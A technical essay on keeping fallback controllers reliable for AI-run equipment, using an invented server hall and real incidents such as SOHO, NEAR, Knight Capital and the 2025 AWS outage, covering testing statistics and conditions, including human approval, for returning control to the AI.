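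SOHO's fallback was an emergency mode that ran on hardwired circuits, independent of the main control computer. It fired thrusters to keep the spacecraft pointing at the Sun until people on the ground intervened. Three gyroscopes measured how fast the spacecraft was rolling.

| Gyro | Purpose | Condition on the evening of 24 June |
|---|---|---|
| A | Measures roll for the emergency mode | Stopped, with its automatic restart disabled |
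| B | Detects excessive roll and triggers the emergency mode | Set to show 20 times the true rate |
| C | Measures roll for the main computer when it uses thrusters | Working |

To reduce wear on SOHO's gyros, the team decided in late 1996 to run them less often. In February 1997 the flight operations team edited a procedure named A_CONFIG_N, which until then had only changed the gyros' settings after a calibration. The edit added an option to stop Gyro A. The emergency mode needed that gyro, so any procedure that stopped it also had to enable a function to restart it in an emergency. The older procedure for stopping gyros included the enable command, but the edited one lacked it because the person who wrote the change didn't know the system well enough. An engineer from the manufacturer had explained the requirement by email when the team discussed changes to the other gyro procedures.

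The procedure, A_CONFIG_N, kept its old name even though it now stopped a gyro. The plan for a day's work was a list of procedure names, so someone reading it would not see the change. The change request circulated only within the flight operations team, and neither ESA nor the manufacturer learned of it. The team tested its changes on a simulator, but NASA Safety Center's *The Million-Mile Rescue* points out that the team tested each one separately and never all of them together.

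The team then didn't use the faulty option for 16 months. SOHO entered its emergency mode four times before 24 June 1998 and recovered each time, but the team didn't use the new option on any of those occasions, so the recoveries couldn't reveal the defect. On 24 June, a scheduling problem with the ground antennas led the team to put the gyro calibration on the same day as a manoeuvre that needed the gyros. There was no reason to stop a gyro between the two, but the updated script used the new option.

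The rest happened in under five and a half hours. The times are local to the control centre in Maryland.

1. At 7:16 p.m., Gyro B triggered the emergency mode. An error in another procedure had left it on its high setting, so a harmless roll looked 20 times faster than it was. The team found and corrected this setting but did not notice that Gyro A had failed to restart.
2. At 10:20 p.m., as a normal step in the recovery, the main computer began to use Gyro A. The stopped gyro read zero, but the computer adjusted the reading for the small drift it would have had while spinning, and so calculated a rotation that did not exist. From the stored drift figure, the false error would have grown to about 0.14 degrees in 14 minutes. The computer then fired thrusters to correct it, which made the spacecraft roll. Gyro B, now measuring correctly, triggered the emergency mode again at 10:35 p.m., 44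 seconds after the thrusters had started.
3. Gyro A showed no roll and Gyro B showed a varying one. The team quickly decided that Gyro B was faulty and switched it off at 11:53 p.m. The rules required a formal review before anyone declared a key component failed, but nobody called one.
4. At 12:20 a.m., the main computer took over with Gyro A again, and about 15 minutes later it fired the thrusters as before. This time no gyro was watching for excessive roll. The roll increased until SOHO was pointing more than five degrees away from the Sun, which triggered the emergency mode for the third time at 12:38 a.m. The emergency mode depended on Gyro A, so it could not stabilise the spacecraft. The last data arrived shortly before 12:44 a.m.

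The designers intended the emergency mode to protect SOHO for at least 48 hours, so that engineers could find the cause before doing anything risky. The team began the first recovery about two hours after the first emergency entry, and the second only 46 minutes after the second entry. With Gyro A stopped, the team could not have relied on the full 48 hours, but checking the gyro would have taken much less time. The investigators concluded that checking it at any point in the five hours would have prevented the loss.

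Under the written procedure, the team was supposed to make this check and look at the last three sets of data that SOHO had stored before each emergency. The team did neither. Four minutes after the first emergency entry, it had moved back to its old control room, which couldn't easily display the stored data, a defect reported in 1994. The team may also have hurried because a similar shortcut in March 1998 had done no lasting damage, even though it sent SOHO straight from one emergency entry into another. The investigators thought this had given the team false confidence.

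Engineers regained contact with SOHO on 3 August and had it fully working on 25 September. All 12 instruments were intact after temperatures between −120 °C and 100 °C.

A similar edit in the server hall might change a maintenance procedure so that it switches off the standby chiller to save wear and leaves its automatic start disabled. The AI would keep the hall cool, and the daily plan would still list the procedure as "monthly chiller check".

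### NEAR: a contingency script that nobody had tested

Six months after the loss of SOHO, a missing command caused trouble on NEAR, another spacecraft without AI, which was on its way to the asteroid Eros. On 20 December 1998, NEAR started its main engine for a planned 15-minute burn, but its software stopped the engine within a fraction of a second. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (1999), the final report of a review board, explains that starting the engine gave the spacecraft a normal sideways jolt, probably of more than 0.15 m/s². The software's safety limit was 0.10 m/s².

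The engine had produced a similar jolt in its only earlier burn, in July 1997, but that jolt stayed below the limit. Santo (2002), in *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*, attributes this to luck and notes that the spacecraft was 10% heavier at the time. The extra mass would have reduced a jolt of 0.15 m/s² only to about 0.14, so something else had probably changed. Engineers saw the jolt in the 1997 data but took it for a measurement error, and the limit stayed the same as the spacecraft used fuel and grew lighter.

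Stopping the engine triggered a contingency script, which should have switched the steering from thrusters back to reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that normally turn the spacecraft, but the command was missing. NEAR turned towards the Sun on its thrusters, built up too much momentum and overshot. It was out of contact for 27 hours, lost 29 kg of fuel and reached its orbit around Eros 13 months late.

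The 1997 version of the script contained the command, and the board could not establish when or why it disappeared. One possible explanation is that the team started using a new script-writing tool between the two burns and had to transfer some of the old scripts by hand.

Before the burn, the team had simulated a successful burn but not an aborted one. It had two simulators. One ran entirely in software and left out the spacecraft's automatic fault responses, so it couldn't have revealed the error. The other used copies of the flight computers and could have revealed it, but it was awkward to set up and often gave strange results, which people had learned to ignore. When engineers simulated aborted burns after the accident, every run showed the script's harmful effect, so one such test beforehand would have been enough to find the defect.

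The missing command doesn't explain why NEAR took so long to recover. Its fault protection should have regained control quickly, as it did in simulations, and after more than 128 of them the board still didn't know the reason for the delay. But the board thought that without the script error, the team could probably have carried out one of the backup burns and reached Eros on schedule. The engineers had tested the fault-protection rules before launch, but with older versions of the programs than the spacecraft was running in December 1998.

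### Ways to detect drift

No single method detects every kind of drift.

| Method | Someone edited the fallback | The environment changed | The AI changed how it operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare settings with an approved copy | Detects it, unless the approved copy has the same mistake | Misses it | Misses it |
| Run the fallback in parallel | Detects wrong commands | Detects it if the commands become implausible | Misses it without a simulation of what follows |
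| Planned switchover | Detects it if the test uses the edited part | Detects it if the test takes place in the new conditions | Detects it if the test starts from the AI's usual settings |
| Regular use | Detects it soon after the edit | Detects gradual changes | Detects it if switchovers start from the AI's usual settings |

### Comparing settings with an approved copy

For this check, a program reads the fallback's scripts and settings from the equipment and compares them line by line with a copy engineers have approved. The check takes almost no work and can run every night. Comparing NEAR's 1998 script with the 1997 one would have shown the missing command, and somebody could then have asked why it was gone.

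The comparison should cover the contents of each file as well as its name or version number. SOHO's procedure changed but kept its name, and NEAR's investigators found two different programs both labelled version 1.11. They also found that the team's tool for reading stored settings gave some wrong values. The tool had caused a problem before, but nobody had repaired it. A comparison made with a faulty tool can show a false match.

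An approved copy can also contain the mistake. SOHO's flight operations team had put its edited procedure into service through its own change process, so comparing the copy in use with the team's latest version would have shown no difference. An engineer who didn't write the change should therefore compare each new version with the last one that worked in practice. SOHO's investigators recommended revalidating the whole script after any change.

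The comparison should include the state of the equipment, such as which chillers are set to start automatically. Investigators discovered that three of SOHO's four battery discharge regulators, which let the spacecraft draw on its batteries, had been disconnected for several months without anyone noticing. A nightly list of every reserve that isn't ready would have revealed this. The investigators found no evidence that the disconnection contributed to the loss of control, though it may have shortened the final transmission.

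### Running the fallback in parallel

In a parallel run, the fallback reads the live sensors and calculates its commands while the AI keeps controlling the equipment. A program logs the fallback's commands without sending them to the equipment. Developers use the same setup with the roles reversed, called shadow mode, to test a new AI.

The AI and the fallback will normally disagree, since an AI that always matched the fallback would add little, so the alarm should respond to a change in the usual difference between them. Suppose the AI in the hall usually commands a water temperature 3 to 5 °C higher than the older rules do. A gap of 4 °C is normal, but a gap of 10 °C is cause for concern. So is a gap of exactly zero for a week, which might mean that the program is logging the AI's commands twice.

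A parallel run can't show whether the equipment would respond to the fallback's commands. In the BACnet example, the older rules sent the correct water temperature, but a command from the crashed AI kept it from taking effect. A log of the older rules' commands would have shown nothing wrong. A parallel run also can't show what would happen after the fallback took over, because the temperatures it reads during the run result from the AI's decisions.

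A simulation can partly fill this gap. Once an hour, a program could read the hall's actual temperature, its load and which chillers are running, then calculate what would happen if the AI and all cooling stopped at that moment. If the hall were at 27 °C, the simulation would show it reaching its temperature limit a minute before the standby chiller was ready.

Someone has to keep the simulator up to date for this to work. SOHO's simulator lacked some of the changes the team had made to the spacecraft's software. Before the busy week in June 1998, NASA's simulation had indicated problems with the planned sequence, and ESA's had given different results. Staff were still studying the discrepancy while the plan was under way, and it distracted one of the few people who knew the spacecraft well. If a simulation predicts trouble, it is safer to delay the operation until someone has explained the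 result.

### Planned switchovers and regular use

In a planned switchover, staff stop the AI and let the fallback run the plant. How they stop it determines how much they test.

| How the test begins | What it tests |
|---|---|
| An operator selects the fallback on a screen | The fallback and the equipment |
| An engineer blocks the AI's heartbeat | The monitor and the transfer as well |
| An engineer disconnects the AI's server and its network link | Also whether the fallback depends on either of them |

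A test started from the screen is the easiest to arrange, but it doesn't check whether the system can detect that the AI has stopped. If the monitor that detects this has failed, the fallback could pass the test every month and still never start in a real emergency.

Amazon's engineers distrust fallbacks because defects in unused code stay hidden, so they regularly use any fallback they can't avoid. In one arrangement AWS describes, a service runs both the normal method and the fallback all the time and chooses between their answers at random when both return one. A defect in either then shows up in everyday work, while the other still functions. AWS no longer calls such an arrangement a fallback.

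The hall can't cool its water to two temperatures at once, but it can alternate between controllers. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the ordinary rules ran the plant every second day, which would give 59 switchovers to the rules in about four months. Most operators would find that expensive. If the AI saves 10% of the cooling energy, running the older rules one day in 30 gives up a thirtieth of that saving, or about 0.3% of the energy. It also gives staff practice with the older rules, which helps them keep their manual skills.

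Regular use mostly tests ordinary conditions. If ten halls switch over on ten different days, operators don't learn what happens when all ten switch at once. A fallback that runs only on the first Sunday of each month is never tested under a weekday load. The schedule should cover different times, weather conditions and numbers of halls.

### Alarms for a silent fallback

A fallback that works well can hide that the AI has stopped. The hall stays cool, nobody complains, and the plant can run on its backup for months. If the fallback then fails, nothing is left to take over. Some customers whose web agents stayed on an older Claude model after Fable 5 returned may have been in a similar position.

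At AWS, a service may go for months with few retries (repeats of failed requests) and then depend on them heavily in a situation nobody has tested. AWS engineers therefore track the overall retry rate and set alarms for when retries become frequent.

The hall needs an alarm for how long the fallback has been in control and another for how often it takes over. Suppose it normally takes over once every two weeks, at unrelated times, which is an average of 0.5 times a week. The probability of four or more switchovers in one week is

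1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2 + 0.5³/6) = 0.0018

An alarm set at four switchovers a week would therefore go off falsely about once in 11 years, and one set at two about once every 11 weeks. False alarms will be more common if the switchovers come in clusters, as network failures do.

Someone must then investigate the cause. Ground software problems had triggered two of SOHO's earlier emergency entries, and a comprehensive review of the software and procedures had been recommended, but the flight operations team prioritized other tasks. The review would have been a good opportunity to find the missing enable command.

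### What a run of successful tests shows

Some faults appear only occasionally. A chiller may start 19 times out of 20, for example, and a few successful tests say little about it. If R is the fallback's true success rate and tests are independent, the probability that n tests in a row succeed is Rⁿ. The number of tests needed to support a success rate of at least R with confidence C, when none of them fails, is

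n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

Quality Digest, a trade magazine on quality control, gives this formula and calculates that 59 samples without a failure support a success rate of at least 95% at 95% confidence. If the fallback failed 5% of the time, the probability of 59 straight successes would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | Time needed at one test a month |
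|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | About 2½ years |
| 5% or more | 59 | Almost 5 years |
| 1% or more | 299 | Almost 25 years |

If one test fails, the number of tests needed for the 5% level rises from 59 to 93. An operator who repairs the fault can start a new count but should not leave the failed test out of the old one.

The formula assumes that every test has the same probability of failure and that one result doesn't affect the next. Ten tests in one afternoon with a warm chiller provide closer to one test's worth of evidence than ten. A company with ten halls could collect 59 tests in six months by pooling their results, but only if the halls are alike, and few are after some years of repairs.

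The tests must also resemble the emergencies in which the plant will need the fallback. Even a hundred successful engine burns on NEAR's simulators would not have tested the abort script. Tests on cool nights, with the AI working properly and staff standing by, show only how the fallback performs under those conditions.

Finally, the fallback must stay the same throughout the tests. SOHO's four earlier recoveries tested a configuration in which Gyro A could restart, so they provided no evidence about one in which it couldn't. After an important edit, or after the AI moves to a new operating range, the count restarts from zero. Few plants will therefore ever collect 299 valid tests, and a supplier who claims a failure rate below 1% should have to show where the tests came from.

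One test is enough to find a defect that appears every time, like the one in NEAR's script. Twenty varied tests that cover hot days, full load, a dead network link and a simultaneous loss in several halls will probably find more defects than 59 repetitions of the easiest case, although they support a weaker statistical claim.

### How often to test

Other faults arise at some moment and then stay, such as a disabled chiller or a wrong setting. How long the fallback is out of action depends on how soon the next test finds the fault. Let λ be the number of such faults a year and T the time between tests in years. A fault is equally likely to arise at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average share of time for which the fallback doesn't work is then about

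U = λ × T / 2

If hidden faults arise once in ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year, yearly tests give U = 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 5%. Monthly tests give 0.1 × (1/12) / 2 = 0.4%.

This approximation assumes that faults arise at a constant rate, that each test finds every fault, that staff repair faults at once and that λ × T is small. A repair time of one week adds about 0.2 percentage points, which hardly matters with yearly tests but increases the figure for monthly tests by almost half.

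Tests that miss some faults are a more serious problem. Suppose the monthly test can detect only 80% of faults because it always starts from the operator's screen. The other 20% occur 0.02 times a year and remain until a real emergency or a more thorough test reveals them. Over five years without either, they make the fallback unavailable for an average of 0.02 × 5 / 2 = 5% of the time. Total unavailability with monthly tests is then about 5.3%, no better than with one thorough test a year. An operator who can add only a little testing should usually make the tests more complete before making them more frequent.

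### When tests do harm

Every planned switchover briefly puts the plant under the control of a program that may not work. It also wears out equipment. The SOHO spacecraft's gyros had a limited life, so running one just to check that it would start left less of that life for when it was needed.

An operator can include this risk when choosing the interval between tests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the hall's AI stops twice a year, that hidden faults arise 0.1 times a year, and that each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident as bad as a failed switchover.

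| Time between tests | Failed switchovers a year | Incidents caused by tests a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| Three months | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.029 |
| One month | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| One week | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.054 |

All the other intervals in the table are better than yearly tests, but going from monthly to weekly does more harm than good. It prevents about 0.006 failed switchovers a year and adds 0.040 incidents. If D is the number of times a year the plant needs the fallback and h the chance that a test causes harm, the best interval is

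T = √(2h / (D × λ)) = √(0.002 / 0.2) = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

In practice, h and λ are usually guesses, but a rough estimate is good enough because the total changes little near the best interval. If the chance of harm were four times as high, the best interval would change by only a factor of two.

Staff can reduce the harm by testing at low load, keeping someone ready to restore normal control, and setting a temperature at which the test must stop. These precautions can make the test less representative. In the hall at full load, a complete loss of cooling at 24 °C would raise the temperature to 30 °C before the standby chiller was ready. That is too close to the 32 °C limit for a routine test, and a rule to stop at 28 °C would end the test after 4 minutes, before the fallback had restored cooling.

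If customers' computing jobs are light and the heat falls to 0.5 MW, the hall warms by half a degree a minute and reaches 27 °C after 6 minutes, so the test can run to the end. The test measures how long detection, transfer and start-up take, which probably depends little on the load. It doesn't show whether the chiller can carry the full load, but staff can check that separately by running the chiller at full output while the other chillers stand ready. If the total time has risen from 6 minutes to 7, the engineer can compare it with the time to harm at full load, starting from the temperature the AI now maintains. At 25 °C the time to harm is also 7 minutes, so the AI would have to keep the hall cooler until someone had made the fallback faster.

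## Correcting a fallback and returning control to the AI

Testing misses some faults in a fallback program, and they appear only when the program is running the plant. Operators then have to correct the program while it controls the equipment, and afterwards decide when to return control to the AI. A mistake at either stage can do more damage than the original fault.

### Correcting a fallback while it runs

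Suppose the AI in the invented server hall has stopped and the older rules have taken over. The control-room display shows 22 °C, but an engineer in the hall notices that the air feels warm. The engineer could work in this order:

1. Find out which program is in control. The engineer reads the command that each chiller is following and checks which program sent it, because an old command from the AI or a technician's forgotten override may still be in force.
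2. Compare the fallback's readings with independent ones. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI's output against other sources, such as separate temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. The same checks work on a fallback. Here, a handheld thermometer shows 26 °C, and 27 °C ten minutes later.
3. Decide whether the plant can wait. At 0.1 °C a minute, the hall will reach its 32 °C limit in 50 minutes, which leaves some time to look for the cause.
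4. Override the smallest faulty part. The engineer finds that the rules are relying on a sensor that someone moved next to a cold-air outlet, tells them to ignore it, and leaves everything else running. Switching off the whole fallback would also stop the parts that work.
5. Record every change, with the time, the old and new values and the engineer's name. Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter for engineers who run online services, recommends keeping such a record during the work and maintaining a clear line of command. Otherwise two engineers may each correct the same reading.

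Engineers disagree about how much to investigate before acting. The O'Reilly essay *Generic mitigations* recommends applying a general remedy first and finding the cause later, because users suffer while engineers investigate. But the operators of the SOHO spacecraft lost it by rushing two recoveries without checking a gyro.

Whether the engineer should investigate or act first usually depends on how soon harm would occur. If the hall is steady at 25 °C, the engineer should investigate first. If it is warming by a degree a minute, the engineer should first do something that helps whatever the cause, such as refusing new computing jobs. Staff need to have tried that measure beforehand. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* warns that a risky remedy can prolong the outage it was supposed to end.

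### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after old code on one of its servers began sending unwanted orders. One of the firm's attempts to stop the problem started the same code on seven more servers. The system was a conventional order router, not an AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

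The router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A yes/no marker on an order once switched on a router function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when a customer's order was complete, and didn't retest the function.

Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers in stages. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the same marker for a different purpose. A technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

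On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into over 4 million trades in 397 million shares, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each of those minutes.

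While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Only that code had kept the marker from starting Power Peg there. Incoming orders still carried the marker, so Power Peg started on those servers too. The SEC says this made the problem worse but doesn't estimate how much of the loss it caused.

The old code had presumably done no harm for years because no orders carried the marker. Knight restored the earlier program but not the conditions that had made it harmless. The same could happen in the hall. Suppose last year's cooling rules read a signal on channel 7 as "standby chiller running", and an electrician has since reused channel 7 for a door alarm. If an engineer reinstalls those rules, they will treat an open door as a sign that the standby chiller is on. An earlier version is therefore safe only if the equipment, the settings and the messages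 from other programs still suit it.

Knight's staff also had trouble with the first step, finding out which program was responsible. The unexplained trades collected in an account that held positions from several sources. The account's $2 million limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The main monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so viewers had to know them already.

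A much simpler check would have helped. The SEC notes that Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The equivalent check in the hall is to compare how many chillers the fallback has ordered to start against how many the load requires.

The SEC also found that staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. In this case, disconnecting the router at once would have been better than investigating while it ran, because harm was growing by the second and a broker can stop sending orders, unlike a server hall, which has to keep removing heat.

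### Going back or repairing

Engineers often return to an earlier version because it is quick. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined failures at Microsoft. Bugs in the code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but only 7.6% of the remedies were changes to the code. Engineers under time pressure preferred faster measures, such as going back to the previous version.

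Sillito and Kutomi (2020) analysed 30 software failures in *Failures and Fixes*, 15 of them from interviews with engineers. Of those 15, engineers resolved four by installing a corrected version and three by returning to an earlier version. In two of those three, they also had to clean up log files or clear stored copies of data, because restoring the earlier version didn't undo what the faulty one had left behind. One of these two failures began when someone accidentally installed 12-month-old settings, which broke several services that depended on them. The engineers mostly recalled memorable cases, so the counts don't show how common each remedy is.

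| | Going back | Repairing the current version |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | A version that recently worked with the present equipment | A known cause |
| Speed | Usually minutes | Often hours or days |
| Main danger | The old version no longer suits its surroundings | The repair contains a new mistake |
| Stored data | May be in a form that the old version misreads | Still needs correcting if the fault altered it |
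| Suitable case in the hall | Yesterday's update made the rules start the wrong chiller | One temperature threshold is wrong |

Before going back to an old version, an engineer should list everything that has changed since it last ran, then try it on one machine and watch the result. If Knight had removed the new code from a single server and watched its output, staff would probably have seen it misbehave like the eighth server. After a repair, a second person should check that the change has reached every machine. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of this kind could have prevented the event.

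### Why the AWS outage outlasted its cause

Fixing a fault doesn't always end the outage it caused. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia made DynamoDB, a widely used database, unreachable. Engineers corrected the fault in under three hours, but some services took more than a day longer to recover. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to a conventional automatic system, not an AI.

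This system maintained DNS records, the directory entries that programs use to find a service. One program wrote plans for the entries, and three copies of a second program carried them out. Each copy checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in use. While one copy was running unusually slowly that night, a second copy applied a much newer plan, which the slow copy then overwrote with its old one. The second copy's routine clean-up deleted the old plan, which left the database's main entry empty. People had to repair this because the automatic system couldn't.

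The slow copy's check was correct when it was made but out of date by the time the copy relied on it. An AI that returns after an absence can make the same mistake with anything it remembers.

| Time (Pacific) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | The directory entry became empty |
| 12:38 a.m., 20 October | Engineers identified the source of the problem |
| 2:25 a.m. | They restored the directory |
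| 4:14 a.m. | They limited new work and began restarting some of the machines that manage AWS's servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | Those machines had regained contact with every server, and a backlog of network settings began to move |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings were reaching new servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers could start new virtual servers normally |
| 4:05 a.m., 21 October | Operators restored the last of the affected data-analysis clusters |

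The long delay began with the program that manages AWS's physical servers. It holds a "lease" on each server, a record of contact that expires unless renewed. Renewal depended on the database, so leases ran out during the outage. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this state congestive collapse, and its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it.

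An invented example shows why such a queue can't clear itself. A program handles 100 requests a minute, and a request expires after 5 minutes. If 2,000 arrive together, it completes 500 in the first 5 minutes. The other 1,500 expire, and their senders resubmit them at the back of the queue. The program then spends 15 minutes working through the expired requests, and by then the new ones have expired too, so it stays busy but completes nothing more. If someone empties the queue and admits 100 requests a minute, the program finishes the remaining 1,500 in 15 minutes. AWS's engineers did much the same by restarting machines, which cleared their queues, and limiting incoming work.

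A company whose AI runs ten halls could have a similar problem if they all reconnect at once and upload an hour of stored readings. It is safer to reconnect one hall at a time and send the current readings before the stored ones.

Automatic switchovers made part of the outage worse. AWS's health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so the results alternated between "failed" and "healthy", and the system took working capacity out of service. Engineers switched off this automatic response at 9:36 a.m., which fixed the connection errors, and restored it at 2:09 p.m., after the servers had recovered. AWS's customer-support site moved to another region as designed but then blocked legitimate users. Its designers had planned for a supporting system that stopped responding, but this one returned invalid responses.

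AWS disabled the two directory programs worldwide and said it would correct the timing fault and add protections before turning them back on. It is also building tests of the procedure for renewing leases. This account comes from AWS, which was at fault, but it is detailed and describes several of its own design errors.

### Beds that lost their controls

The outage also affected Eight Sleep's beds, which heat, cool and change position. A program called Autopilot adjusts them to the user's sleep phases and depends on cloud servers. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that some beds kept heating at full power and others stayed in a sitting position. One owner unplugged hers. The motors and heaters still worked, but people could no longer control them.

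Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised and promised to make the beds outage-proof, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025). The company began releasing an offline mode within days. Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* explains that the phone app connects directly to the bed over Bluetooth. During a cloud outage, the user can switch the bed on or off, set the temperature, lay the base flat and silence an alarm. Autopilot is suspended, the user can't save new alarms, and the bed doesn't switch itself on at the scheduled bedtime.

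During an outage, the user has to adjust the bed's temperature manually, but they may be asleep when the outage begins. If they overheat, the bed won't turn the heat down for them. Having the bed switch to a preset moderate temperature after an hour without contact would solve this problem. Storing the bedtime schedule in the bed would also remove one of the limitations.

The way the mode starts is another possible weakness. The bed is meant to activate it automatically after five minutes without Wi-Fi, though Eight Sleep planned that feature for a second release. In a cloud outage, company staff have to turn it on for the affected beds, but Eight Sleep doesn't explain how their instruction reaches a bed when the cloud is down. AWS engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery, so staff shouldn't assume their controls will work during the outage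 they are responding to.

During the outage, the bed stores its measurements and uploads them afterwards so that Autopilot can finish processing them. This is good practice as long as the program treats them as past readings. For example, it can use a 3 a.m. temperature that arrives at 8 a.m. to improve a sleep report, but it shouldn't use that temperature to set the heating.

### Conditions for returning control

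Two papers on Simplex, the design that pairs a complex controller with a simpler one, treat the return as a separate decision. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives it a condition of its own, distinct from the one that triggers the fallback. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the complex controller gets control back once the system is "safe and stable". That condition describes the machine. It leaves out why the complex controller failed and whether it knows what has happened since. For a plant that can run on its fallback for hours, six conditions are reasonable:

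1. Staff understand why the AI stopped. Waiting to see whether the fault recurs is a weak substitute. If an unexplained fault recurs at random once an hour on average, the chance that it stays hidden for 30 minutes is e^(−0.5), or 61%. It takes three hours to reduce that chance to 5%.
2. The AI has a fresh picture of the environment. It has read every important value again and marked its older readings as history. An agent that keeps notes also needs to check them.
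3. Someone has reconciled what happened in the AI's absence, including repairs, manual overrides and temporary settings. In October 2011, Knight used test data for a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and one of its trading desks was still using the data when trading began on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million.
4. The AI has completed a trial, first without control and then with limited authority. For example, it might adjust the water temperature by up to 1 °C but not stop a chiller.
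5. The plant has been stable for a minimum period, which should be longer than its slowest important response.
6. A named person has seen this evidence and approved the return.

### When the AI resumes from an hour-old memory

The following timeline uses invented figures for the server hall. The plant has four chillers that can each remove 0.4 MW of heat. A stopped chiller can't restart for 15 minutes, and then needs 5 minutes to reach full output.

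| Time | What happens | Heat load | Chillers running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | The AI crashes | 0.7 MW | 1 and 2 |
| 13:10 | The older rules take over and start an extra chiller | 0.7 MW | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 13:30 | Customers start more jobs, and the rules add a chiller | 1.1 MW | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| 13:45 | A technician shuts down chiller 2 because of a leak | 1.1 MW | 1, 3 and 4 |
| 14:00 | The AI restarts and immediately regains control | 1.1 MW | 1 |

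At 14:00, the AI's latest saved reading is from 13:00, when the load was 0.7 MW and two chillers were enough. The AI orders chillers 1 and 2 to run and the others to stop. This command would have been right at 13:00, and the plausibility check accepts it because every part is within the permitted range. But chiller 2 is out of service, so only 0.4 MW of cooling remains, and the hall starts to warm from 24 °C by 0.7 °C a minute.

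The air reaches 26 °C just before 14:03, and the older rules take control again. They send start commands to chillers 3 and 4, but neither can start until 14:15. The hall passes its 32 °C limit at about 14:11. The AI would have received a complete set of new readings at 14:05, too late to prevent the harm from its first command.

Staff could still save the hall by reducing the load. If they cut it to 0.5 MW at 14:05, when the air is at 27.5 °C, the hall warms by only 0.1 °C a minute and has 45 minutes left.

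Limiting the AI's authority would have helped even without fresh data. Suppose the AI may stop only one chiller in its first hour back in control, and it stops chiller 4. Chillers 1 and 3 remove 0.8 MW, and the hall warms by 0.3 °C a minute. Chiller 4 can restart at 14:15 and reaches full output at 14:20, when the hall is at 30 °C, which is too warm but still below the limit.

A return that met all six conditions would take longer. Staff find and fix the cause of the crash, such as a full disk. By 14:05 the AI has fresh readings and a record of the technician's repair. For the next 30 minutes it calculates commands without sending them to the equipment, while the plant stays stable. The supervisor compares the AI's commands with those from the older rules and approves the return at 14:35. The AI then controls only the water temperature for an hour, with a smooth transfer at each stage, and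 regains control of the chillers at 15:35. If the AI normally reduces power use by 25 kW, the extra 95 minutes waste about 40 kWh at most, which costs a few dollars.

### Automatic return or a person's approval

Control must return to the AI automatically when a machine can't wait for a person, such as a drone whose safety controller takes over for two seconds at a time. Automatic return also suits short, frequent interruptions. If a network link drops for 15 seconds several times a day, a supervisor who has to approve every return will soon approve them without checking.

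The argument against automatic return is that the monitor may be wrong about the AI. Chen and colleagues found that people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Some of the AI services were still in development, which partly explains the difference. An AI service may pass its monitor's checks while still giving poor answers, and automatic return would then put it back in control. CISA also warns that when an AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice.

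A rough calculation helps with the choice. Let c be the cost of waiting for approval, H the harm from a bad return, and p the probability that an automatic return would be bad and that a person would have prevented it. Approval is worthwhile if

p × H > c

Suppose waiting an hour for approval costs $3 in electricity and $57 in staff time, and a bad return would do $60,000 of damage. Approval is then worthwhile if it prevents at least one bad return for every 1,000 returns. The risk is probably much higher than that after an unexplained crash or an hour in which technicians have been working on the chillers, and probably lower after a 15-second network failure.

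The balance changes if the fallback is dangerous or close to its time limit, because waiting then does far more harm than wasting electricity. The supervisor must also be able to prevent a bad return to AI control. Approval by a supervisor who sees only a green light adds little but delay. The approval screen should show why the AI stopped, what changed while it was stopped, its proposed commands beside the fallback's, and the limits that apply. Knight's monitoring screen didn't display its limits.

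The hall could use both methods. The AI returns automatically if the cause was a brief loss of the network link, its readings are up to date, and nobody has changed a setting or a machine in the meantime. In all other cases, the supervisor must approve the return. Repeated short failures may have a cause that nobody has found, so if another failure follows three automatic returns in a day, the fallback keeps control until someone has investigated.
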